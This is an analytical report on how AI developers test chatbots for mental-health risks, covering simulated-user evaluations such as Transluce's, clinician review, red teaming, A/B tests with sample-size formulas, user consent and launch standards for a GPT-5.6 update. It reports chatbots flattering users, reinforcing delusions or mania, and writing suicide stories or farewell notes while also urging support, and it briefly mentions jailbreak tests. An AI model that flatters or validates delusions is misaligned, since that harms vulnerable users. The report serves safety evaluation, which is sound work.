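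OpenAI introduced dynamic evaluations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before it released GPT-5.3 Instant. Models had begun to score so well on some of its older tests that little room was left to detect improvement. By August 2026, OpenAI's card for an update to GPT-5.6 had a section on "adversarial" user simulations and, for the first time, separate safety tests for users under 18.

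Some long simulated conversations are not dynamic, because the users' messages are written before the model replies. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to create 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to serious harm, including suicides and psychotic episodes. They varied the users' age, sex and income, and wrote the users' messages so that each person's condition worsened in clinically recognised stages. Four models then replied, over 157,054 turns. An automated grader judged that 37% of the replies it classified would make harm more likely and 53% would make it less likely.

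A test based on real cases is less likely to cover only the dangers its designers imagined. But the users were set to get worse whatever the model wrote, so the experiment could not show whether a good reply would have changed the course of the conversation. The grader also assessed each reply without the conversation before it, so it could miss replies that were harmful only in context.

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final reply, while its dynamic tests grade every reply and report the percentage that comply with policy. Suppose a model writes 20 replies and only the twelfth violates policy, by validating a delusion. The model would pass if only the last reply were graded, score 95% if every reply were graded, and fail if one violation were enough to fail the conversation. In MindEval, a test from the digital health care company Sword Health, the grader reads the whole session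 and scores it from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria.

Grading every reply catches more failures, but the average score doesn't show how they are distributed. Suppose a model scores 98% over conversations of 20 replies. If its failures are spread at random, about a third of the conversations will contain at least one. If they cluster, every reply could fail in 2% of conversations and none in the rest. The clustered pattern may well be worse, because a person whose delusion is encouraged in every reply gets no sensible reply to compare with the others. A company should therefore also publish how many conversations contained a failure, and how many failures the worst ones contained.

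### The Transluce evaluation

The largest independent test of this kind came in August 2026 from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of models released since May 2024 and 157 artificial users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, formerly xAI), Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but not from Character.AI.

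Automated graders checked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have well-understood effects on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other half, which are more exploratory, during the evaluation. Transluce used human labels and automated diagnostics to check the simulated users and the graders. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats to make the simulated users more realistic, and sent Transluce anonymised patterns but not the conversations themselves.

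The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models were much more likely than older ones to connect the user with human support. Because Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, these results are far better evidence of progress than a comparison between two companies' system cards. The large spread among current models also matters, because a company whose model is near 36% can't blame the difficulty of the problem when a competitor's is near 2%.

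Newer models still did badly when users presented their distress as a task. They helped write stories about suicide even when the details suggested that the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, with the model urging the user to seek support and then writing the story or note. A grader that checks only whether the reply mentions a crisis line would pass it, so a test needs to score helpful and harmful behaviour separately.

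Transluce's averages are based on about 650 conversations for each model variant, which is enough to reveal large differences. But if Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had only about four conversations with each simulated user. If a model fails a particular user in 5% of conversations, there is only a 19% chance that four conversations would include a failure.

### Clinicians, red teams and unscripted use

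Automated graders apply a written standard quickly, but someone has to check that the standard is clinically sound. In October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and compared the new default model with earlier ones. The table shows their verdicts alongside the automated test results and OpenAI's estimates from real conversations.

| Area | Fall in bad replies on the automated test | Fall in production traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
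| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | About 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The first two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so the figures are not strictly comparable. All of them show an improvement, so the update very probably helped, but how much it helped is much less certain. The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every area, and the gap between their results and the automated ones is widest for the two tests that OpenAI had only just created. Random disagreement among clinicians could explain some of this. The automated grader may also give high scores to a style that the model has learned, while experienced clinicians still find fault with the substance.

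Clinician review is slow, and a clinician reading a transcript can't see how a reply affects the person, such as whether they become more frightened or stop taking their medicine. It is probably best to have clinicians review cases where the candidate and the current model behave differently, since the release decision depends on those cases.

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail. The tester starts with a goal, such as getting the model to endorse a delusion, and changes tactics until something works. Testing for misuse can be fairly mechanical. For example, the October addendum describes a test that adds known jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into ignoring its rules) to forbidden requests. On requests about non-violent crime, the not_unsafe score rose from 0.926 to 0.957. To test for psychological harm, the tester has to play somebody who wants comfort or admiration. An adversarial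 simulated user automates part of this work.

A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but its success rate depends on its skill and persistence. It should report how many attempts it made, because one failure in 10 attempts and one in 10,000 call for different decisions. Its members are trying to break the model, so they may overlook harm that occurs without adversarial prompts, such as HH's flattery of people who had simply asked for an opinion.

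Experts can also talk to the model without trying to break it. Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots, does something close to this for its mPACT benchmark (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). Licensed clinicians write scenarios with obvious and subtle signs of risk, and trained psychologists then hold long conversations with the chatbot. A psychologist can follow up on an odd remark and may notice something that no written criterion covers. OpenAI's "vibe check", which is even less structured, was the only check to raise doubts about HH.

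Unscripted testing is limited because there are few experts to do it and they are mentally well. Even a psychologist who acts out a manic episode convincingly does not feel the pull of being told that he is a genius. Experts' impressions are also difficult to compare from one release to the next. Unscripted testing may be most useful as a source of new tests. If an expert finds that the model praises everything, the company can collect 500 ordinary requests for an opinion and measure how often the model responds with praise.

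Ordinary use can also reveal scenarios to test. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that a friend had shown her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A test designer probably wouldn't think of that scenario, but one who has heard of it can test for it.

### Testing the model or the app

Most outside testers reach models through the API, but the consumer app adds a system prompt, may recall earlier conversations, and can show a banner with crisis-line numbers. Testing through the API could therefore make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is for app users.

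OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models in the API and in the consumer apps. Apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the apps. This suggests that API tests are a reasonable guide to current chatbots, and that companies should not assume their apps will make up for a weak model. Transluce could not repeat the comparison for GPT-4o and others of its generation because they were no longer in the apps, so the 69% to 82% range might have been different for people who used them there. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also compares the API with chat interfaces, in an audit of how models respond to disordered and conspiratorial thinking.

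Anthropic runs its well-being tests without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. With Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it says that updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai app largely fixed them. Those updates protect people who use the app, but a companion chatbot that another developer builds on the same model without that prompt would still have the regressions. Companies therefore need to test a model both without a system prompt and with the one its users will get.

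### How much a good score proves

A model can improve on hard prompts while getting worse in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of conversations with distressed users are hard. The old model fails in 10% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest, while the new model fails in 5% and 0.3%. If the company tests only hard conversations, it will see failures halve. Across all conversations with distressed users, however, the failure rate rises from about 0.20% to 0.35%, because the easier ones are much more common. OpenAI found a milder mismatch between test results and actual use with GPT-5.3 Instant, which did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests but not in online experiments. A company can reduce the risk of being misled by adding a large random sample of ordinary conversations to its tests.

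Simulated users may not behave like real ones. A language model playing a manic person may accept a sensible answer sooner than a real person would, or may keep escalating because it was instructed to. Data from real chats helps with vocabulary and topics, but companies can only pass on patterns from conversations they recognised as relevant. The simulations are also short. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, while the heavy users in the study of delusional spirals averaged 82 per conversation. Simulations can't measure effects outside the chat, such as whether a user slept, went to work or called a friend.

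The companies also train their models to meet the standards they test them against. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train its models and to track their performance, and the clinicians in its network both wrote ideal replies and rated the models' replies. A company ought to train its model to meet its own standards, but the more closely training resembles the test, the less one can infer from a high score about situations that neither covers. A model might learn to mention a crisis line whenever the word "suicide" appears, but miss the warning sign when a user mentions giving away his possessions. The replies in which newer models combined support with harmful material are consistent with this kind of partial learning.

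Transluce's results are good evidence that the progress is not just an artefact of the companies' own tests. They don't establish whether the progress extends to emotional reliance or everyday sycophancy, because the evaluation concerned people in crisis. The best protection is a set of private test cases that the training team never sees, some of them written by people outside the company. The company should replace the cases regularly but keep enough old ones to compare models over time.

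Scores from different system cards are rarely comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test conversations, graders and definitions of failure, so 95% in one company's card may be worse than 90% in the other's. One company's figures can also differ between documents. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI reported a score of 91% on suicide and self-harm in its announcement, but 93.3% and 89.0% for two separate categories in the addendum. It describes the scores as compliance with desired behaviour in the announcement and as the absence of disallowed content in the addendum, although the mental health and emotional reliance figures are nearly identical in both. OpenAI also warns that its new tests may change, and that scores for older models can vary slightly from those published at launch.

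A small difference between two models' scores on a single test may be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations and a score of 92.6%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way. A candidate that scores one point lower might be no worse. Running each prompt many times on both models makes a real difference easier to detect.

The choice of automated grader seems to matter less than the choice of test. Flathers and colleagues used three graders from different companies, which ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order. In ImpactBench, which combines 809 measures, the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. Agreement between graders is reassuring, but language models may make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human experts can reveal.

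A common test would make it much easier to compare models. Transluce has published its simulated users, grading instructions and transcripts, and planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. Any company could use these to test a candidate, the current default and several older models before a launch, instead of waiting for outsiders to test the candidate after release. But companies can also train on published material, so outside evaluators will have to keep some simulated users secret.

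## Trying the model on a small share of users

A company can only learn how a new model affects people's lives outside the chat by giving it to real users. It can invite volunteers, run an A/B test on randomly chosen users, or release the model in stages and check the results each time before adding more users.

### Choosing who gets the model

In an opt-in test, users agree to try a model they know is new. The company can ask them about things that chat logs don't record, such as how lonely they feel and how often they see friends. But the volunteers' experience may not match that of other users. Some previews exclude the public. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, because of the models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Such a preview may reveal opportunities for misuse, but it is unlikely to include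 many people who talk to a chatbot because they are lonely.

An A/B test avoids self-selection. If users could choose the new model and those who did turned out lonelier, their loneliness might be the reason they chose it. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in every respect except the model they use, apart from random differences that shrink as the groups grow. The company should keep each user on the same model throughout the test, rather than assigning a model to each conversation, because data from users who switch between models can't show the effect of using the new one for a month.

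Before the test starts, the company has to choose the share of users, the duration and the stopping rule (the results that would end the test early). A larger share lets the company detect smaller effects but exposes more people to a bad model. A longer test gives slow harms time to appear. If the company doesn't fix all three in advance, a team that wants to launch could stop the test on a day when the numbers look good, or extend it in the hope that a bad number will improve.

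A staged rollout might go from 0.01% of users to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then everyone. If the company picks the users at random and compares them with those still on the old model, every stage before the last is also an A/B test. If it starts with paying subscribers, it can't separate the effects of the model from the differences between subscribers and everyone else.

### Why approval and return visits can mislead

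When OpenAI A/B tested the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it counted users' approval and return visits in favour of a model that flattered them. Later experiments help explain how both measures can rise as users become more dependent.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to make five versions that differed in how much they behaved like someone seeking a relationship. Then they randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

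In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who used the relationship-seeking versions said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, although they had not found those versions more helpful.

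A short A/B test would therefore measure a warm model when users find it most appealing. A longer test would correct the ratings somewhat, but perhaps not the return rate.

One possible remedy is to track each person's ratings and return visits together. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is based on trends in questionnaire answers and isn't a diagnosis. A warm model and a deliberately cold one also probably differ more than two successive default models would. Still, a company could count the users whose ratings fall as their visits increase. It would have to survey a random sample, since few people regularly rate a chatbot without being asked.

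Side-by-side comparisons have a similar weakness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

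### Measures that can stop a test

The company also needs to measure harm directly and decide which results will stop the test. It could track the share of users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance, and the share of bad replies in those users' conversations. It could also count people who talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch or through the night.

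Counts of extreme use are more informative here than averages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues, such as pet names and requests for support, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most cues appeared rarely or never for most users, but for a small number of users a single cue could appear in more than half of their conversations.

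Counting users who show signs of crisis and counting the model's bad replies measure different things. A bad reply is clearly the model's doing, but a user may show signs of mania for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A count of bad replies misses any harm from replies that wrongly count as good under the company's standard. Counting bad replies can also require more users, because a bad reply to someone in crisis is rarer than a crisis. Suppose the old model replies badly to 10% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and the new one to 12%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 such users in each group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show these signs in a given week. At that rate, the company would need about 5.5 million users per group to find enough of them in a week.

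OpenAI measures replies in its live tests. For its August 2026 update, it reported no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, but did not say how many users the test included or how long it ran. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the test was large or long enough to detect an increase.

A single event should sometimes stop a test. If a participant dies by suicide and the transcript shows that the new model encouraged it, the company should halt the test while it investigates, even though one death can't establish a rate.

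### How many users a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model raises the weekly rate of signs of psychosis or mania by 20%, from 0.07% to 0.084%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). Each group then needs n users:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

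Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. With the rates above:

n = 7.84 × 0.001539 ÷ 0.00014² ≈ 616,000

This assumes that the company recognises every case and never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of affected users, and a specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the true rate is p, the share of users it flags is:

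q = 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)

The old model would produce flags for 1.0623% of users and the new one for 1.0748%. A 20% rise in real cases thus increases the number of flags by only 1.2%, since most flags are false alarms that occur with either model. Using these rates in the first formula gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.02114 ÷ 0.0001246² ≈ 10.7 million

The share of flagged users who are true cases is 0.90 × 0.0007 ÷ 0.010623, or about 6%.

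The size of the rise matters even more than the quality of the detector. The table gives the number of users needed in each group for one week.

| True rise in the weekly rate | Perfect detector | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 34,000 | 437,000 |
| 20% | 616,000 | 10.7 million |
| 5% | 9.2 million | 170 million |

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and could detect a 20% rise in the rate of harm by including less than 2% of them in a test. A company with 20 million users could not detect that rise with this detector even if everyone took part. A small test may therefore find no difference because it had little chance of finding one. With 100,000 users in each group, the test would have about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result if the rate rose by 20%, and a 5% chance if it did not rise.

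The company can reduce these numbers by comparing the new model's users with everyone still on the old model, so that about 5.4 million people need to receive the new one instead of 10.7 million. It can also improve the detector, where reducing false alarms helps more than reducing missed cases. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lower the 10.7 million to 8.7 million, while raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would lower it to 1.7 million.

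OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. That makes sense for finding people who need help. For comparing two models, a stricter detector that misses more cases may be better, provided it doesn't find only the most obvious ones.

Human review would help even more. If clinicians checked every flag and were always right, the test would need about 684,000 users per group, and they would have to review about 14,600 people's conversations. But clinicians disagree, and many users would object to strangers reading their most private conversations. Without this review, the company would have to expose millions more people to an untested model.

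Review also protects against errors that arise if the detector raises false alarms more often for one model than the other, since the calculation assumes equal rates. If the new model writes in a more emotional style, and the detector reads its replies as well as the user's messages, the false-alarm rate might rise from 1% to 1.0125%. This would produce as many extra flags as a real 20% rise in cases. The reviewers should therefore check flags from both groups without knowing which model each user had.

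By the same arithmetic, the company can detect only very large effects while few people have the model, and smaller ones as the number grows. If it uses the imperfect detector and compares people who have the model with everyone else, then in a week at 0.01% of ChatGPT's users, or 120,000 people, it could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 140%. In a week at 0.1% it could detect a rise of about 43%, and in a week at 1%, about 13%. If it moves to the next stage after a day, it loses much of this protection.

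For the rarest and worst outcomes, such as a death, a test may record no events at all. That is reassuring only up to a point. If each user has a probability p of suffering the event, the probability of seeing none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 100,000 users suffers a given event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 people among a billion users. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the company learns of every event. But the company may never find out that a user went to hospital, which makes a count of zero much weaker evidence that the event is rare.

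### Checking the results before the test ends

A company that waits until the last day to look at the data may leave people using a harmful model for weeks. But if it checks every day, random variation is more likely to produce a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Sequential testing lets the company check results early while keeping the overall error rate under control. The simplest method requires stronger evidence at every check. With five checks, for example, the company would act only on a result that would arise by chance less than about 1.6% of the time, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Another method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. This suits a trial that should stop early only for an overwhelming result, but it is less suitable for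 safety checks, because a serious harm could continue for a long time before the evidence passed the threshold.

The rule for ending the test early can differ for good and bad results. Because a missed harm can damage someone's health and a false alarm only delays the release, it is reasonable to accept a 10% or even 20% risk of stopping a safe model. Good results are a poor reason to shorten the test, since some harms take weeks to develop.

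### How long a test should last

The best-known research on this question is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which announced it in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day and received $100 if they finished.

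The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions. Phang and colleagues had earlier summarised the same trial more favourably for voice, reporting that voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. But the trial did not randomize usage time. If the engaging voice drew lonely people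 into long conversations, for example, its heavy users would differ from heavy text users, and comparing the two groups would undo the benefit of random assignment.

The trial's most widely reported finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

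The trial may also have been too small to detect the effect of a change in personality. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, it could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), but the effect could easily be smaller. And 61% of those recruited did not complete the study, so the results could be biased if people who were doing badly were more likely to drop out.

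Phang and colleagues used a survey to study how heavy users see ChatGPT. It drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from randomly selected users of the voice mode and 1,743 from its heaviest users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, though only a minority of each group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice mode was at first available only on phones. The results suggest which users an update might upset, but they don't show how the chatbot affected users.

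Newer trials have better isolated the effect of a model's behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. At the end, people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They had also become almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family.

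The drop in satisfaction is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. But the effects on the trial's main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. A company that looks only for harm to vulnerable users might miss a slight effect on nearly everyone.

Average effects of this size also take far fewer people to detect than rare crises. A difference of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions for a 20% rise in signs of psychosis. A company could therefore give a few thousand consenting volunteers questionnaires for a month to measure changes in loneliness or attachment, and run a large A/B test to look for crises. If the company randomly assigned the volunteers to the old or the new model, their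 having volunteered would not bias the comparison, though the result might not hold for people who would never volunteer.

The choice of questionnaire affects what such a study finds. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions increased attachment but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. Their estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. A company that measured only well-being would have concluded that the relationship-seeking versions made no difference.

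The results can also depend on when the company asks users how they feel. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot during a one-week study. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, in which daily conversations with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence in a journal. Only students who texted another student became less lonely. Both findings could be true if the relief from a chatbot fades, but a company would draw opposite conclusions depending on whether it asked straight after a session or after two weeks.

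The comparison with human contact was not entirely fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the students had briefly met their texting partners in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The review also describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved college students' well-being compared with students who did not receive it. Long use of a chatbot can sometimes help users, so a test should allow for the possibility that a new model is better than the old one.

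A test of a few days is clearly too short. In a parallel study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had one conversation with a relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding version, and a month later the version they had used made no difference to how much they wanted AI companionship. It did make a difference after four weeks of daily use. Four weeks therefore seems a reasonable minimum for a test of attachment, though it is not enough to show what happens over a year. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off.

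### Keeping some users on the old model

To study effects over months, a company can launch the new model but keep a random 1% of users on the old one. For ChatGPT, this control group would contain about 12 million users, enough to detect a 20% rise in signs of psychosis or mania even with the imperfect detector.

Comparison with the control group would also reveal gradual deterioration. Suppose four updates in a row each raise the rate by 5%. Detecting any one of these increases would require about 170 million users per group, but together they raise the rate by 22%, which a comparison with the control group could show.

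The comparison has practical difficulties. The company has to keep running an old model, and some of the users assigned to it will switch to another account or leave because they want the latest version. Those who leave may differ from those who stay, so the company should analyse people according to the group it first assigned them to. If it releases several updates in the meantime, the comparison shows only their combined effect.

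The main objection to keeping a control group on the old model is that that model may be more dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced a default model that had failed nearly three quarters of the company's hard mental health tests. An experiment that kept 1% of users on the old model would have left 8 million people with it. A company could give urgent safety fixes to both groups and use the control group to study the other changes, or end the comparison once it has good evidence that one model is safer.

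### Testing on people who did not agree to it

In medical research, people normally have to give informed consent before anyone tries a treatment on them. OpenAI and MIT, Kirk and colleagues, and Ibrahim and colleagues all obtained consent and ethics approval for their trials. Companies don't ask for consent in an ordinary A/B test, and the participants may include people in crisis who would have refused.

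Phang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them decide whether to join, especially when the researchers are looking for negative effects. They gave this as one reason for recruiting paid participants instead of experimenting on ordinary users. Yet six months after they published, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that could switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model partway through. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the chatbot would tell users which model was active if they asked, which gives them some information but doesn't ask for their consent.

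The usual reply is that a full launch also exposes people without their consent, but it exposes everyone and leaves no control group to show the model's effects. Suppose an update would raise the weekly rate of signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.084% of users. After a launch to 1.2 billion users, 168,000 more people would show such signs each week, compared with 1,680 in a test on 1% of users. If the results lead the company to withdraw the model, the test spares far more people than it harms.

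This reply is convincing if the company would otherwise have launched the model for everyone. It does not justify testing a model that the company has good reason to think is harmful, or trying a clingier personality just to see whether people come back more often. It also does not justify keeping the test secret, because the 1,680 people in the example bear a risk mainly for others' benefit, and the company could at least have told them.

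Requiring consent only when a company measures well-being could also discourage it from looking for harm. The company could avoid the requirement by measuring clicks and return visits instead, and its users would face the same risk. It makes more sense to base the duty on the risk to users than on what the company records.

Asking every user for full consent would turn an A/B test into an opt-in test, and the people most at risk might not join. A workable compromise would be to tell users when they have a test model and let them switch back. The company could also leave out users under 18 until adults had tried the model for some weeks, and give outside reviewers the power to stop the test. Telling users would affect the results somewhat, because they may judge a model differently if they know it is new. The company could limit this effect by telling the comparison group that it is also in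 a test, without saying which model it has.

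## Deciding to launch when the results conflict

By the time a company has tested a candidate on simulated users and real ones, the results may point in different directions. The new model may be more accurate than the old one but worse with suicidal users, or it may do badly in simulations and show no problem in an A/B test. The company then has five options:

- Block the candidate and return to training.
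- Delay it until developers have fixed a particular problem or finished another test.
- Limit it, for example to adults or to coding.
- Launch it with an added safeguard, such as a filter on its replies.
- Launch it as it is.

In most conflicts, the new model is better except for one bad behaviour, so the most useful option is often something between blocking the update and launching it unchanged. Anthropic, for example, dealt with the regressions in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by changing its app's system prompt.

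### Three standards for a launch

A fixed minimum is a score that every candidate must reach to launch, however well it does on other measures. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* uses a threshold of 95% for each of five severe harms. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The main advantage of a fixed minimum is that it is hard to argue away just before a launch.

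A minimum score means little unless the test stays the same. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on the dynamic self-harm test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, lists the same model at 0.816. With a minimum of 0.9, the model would have passed in March and failed in August. Scores can differ because the test has changed or because OpenAI has retested a different version of the older model. A company that uses a minimum therefore has to rerun old models whenever it changes the test, and then adjust the minimum so that it stays equally hard to reach.

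A fixed minimum also doesn't detect declines that stay above it. A model that falls from 99% to 95.1% still passes a 95% threshold, although its failure rate has risen almost fivefold.

The second standard compares the candidate with the model it would replace, and allows it to be worse only within a non-inferiority margin that the company set in advance. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the candidate fails 1 point more often than the current model in testing. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 points better to 2.5 points worse, the candidate does not pass, because it could be worse by more than the margin. If a larger test narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 1.6 points worse, the candidate passes, even though it is almost certainly a little worse than the current model.

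In a non-inferiority test, the company assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse than its predecessor until the data show otherwise, whereas in an ordinary significance test it starts by assuming that the two are equally safe. A small, uninformative non-inferiority test therefore counts against the launch. But a candidate can pass and still be unsafe if its predecessor was unsafe, so the company should also compare each candidate with a fixed older model.

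The remaining standard is to weigh benefits against harms by estimating how many people the update would help or hurt, and how much. Only this standard can justify accepting slightly worse replies to distressed users in return for much better medical information. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a team that wants to launch can decide how much each benefit and harm counts after seeing the results.

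A sensible policy would combine them. The company could set a fixed minimum standard for the most serious failures, such as encouraging suicide, and a margin for less serious ones. It would then weigh benefits against harms only among candidates that pass both.

### The GPT-5.6 update

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models. Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and everyone on the free plan or the cheaper Go plan got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as their new default. The table shows the share of replies in the dynamic tests that violated OpenAI's policies.

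| Dynamic test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Mental health | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

Sol produced three times as many violating replies on self-harm as the June model. OpenAI called this regression statistically significant and described Sol as "largely comparable" to its predecessor on the other two tests. But violations also more than tripled on emotional reliance and doubled on mental health, from a lower starting point, and Luna's results follow the same pattern. OpenAI discusses only Sol's results on these tests, although far more people use the free plan, which runs Luna.

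OpenAI launched the models because, in online experiments, it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why its offline and online results disagreed.

If OpenAI had applied a 95% minimum, both models would have failed on self-harm and passed the other two tests. That minimum would have been demanding, since none of the earlier models in the comparison reached it on self-harm before the June update. OpenAI writes in the card that it tests models without ChatGPT's surrounding filters to check that their underlying behaviour meets its "safety bar", but it doesn't give a number for that bar in its safety results.

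Sol also fails the comparison with its predecessor, the June version, unless OpenAI was willing to accept a margin of more than 6.6 points. It would have passed easily against the May version, which had about 50% more violations than Sol. The June version is still the right comparison because people were using it and would lose it.

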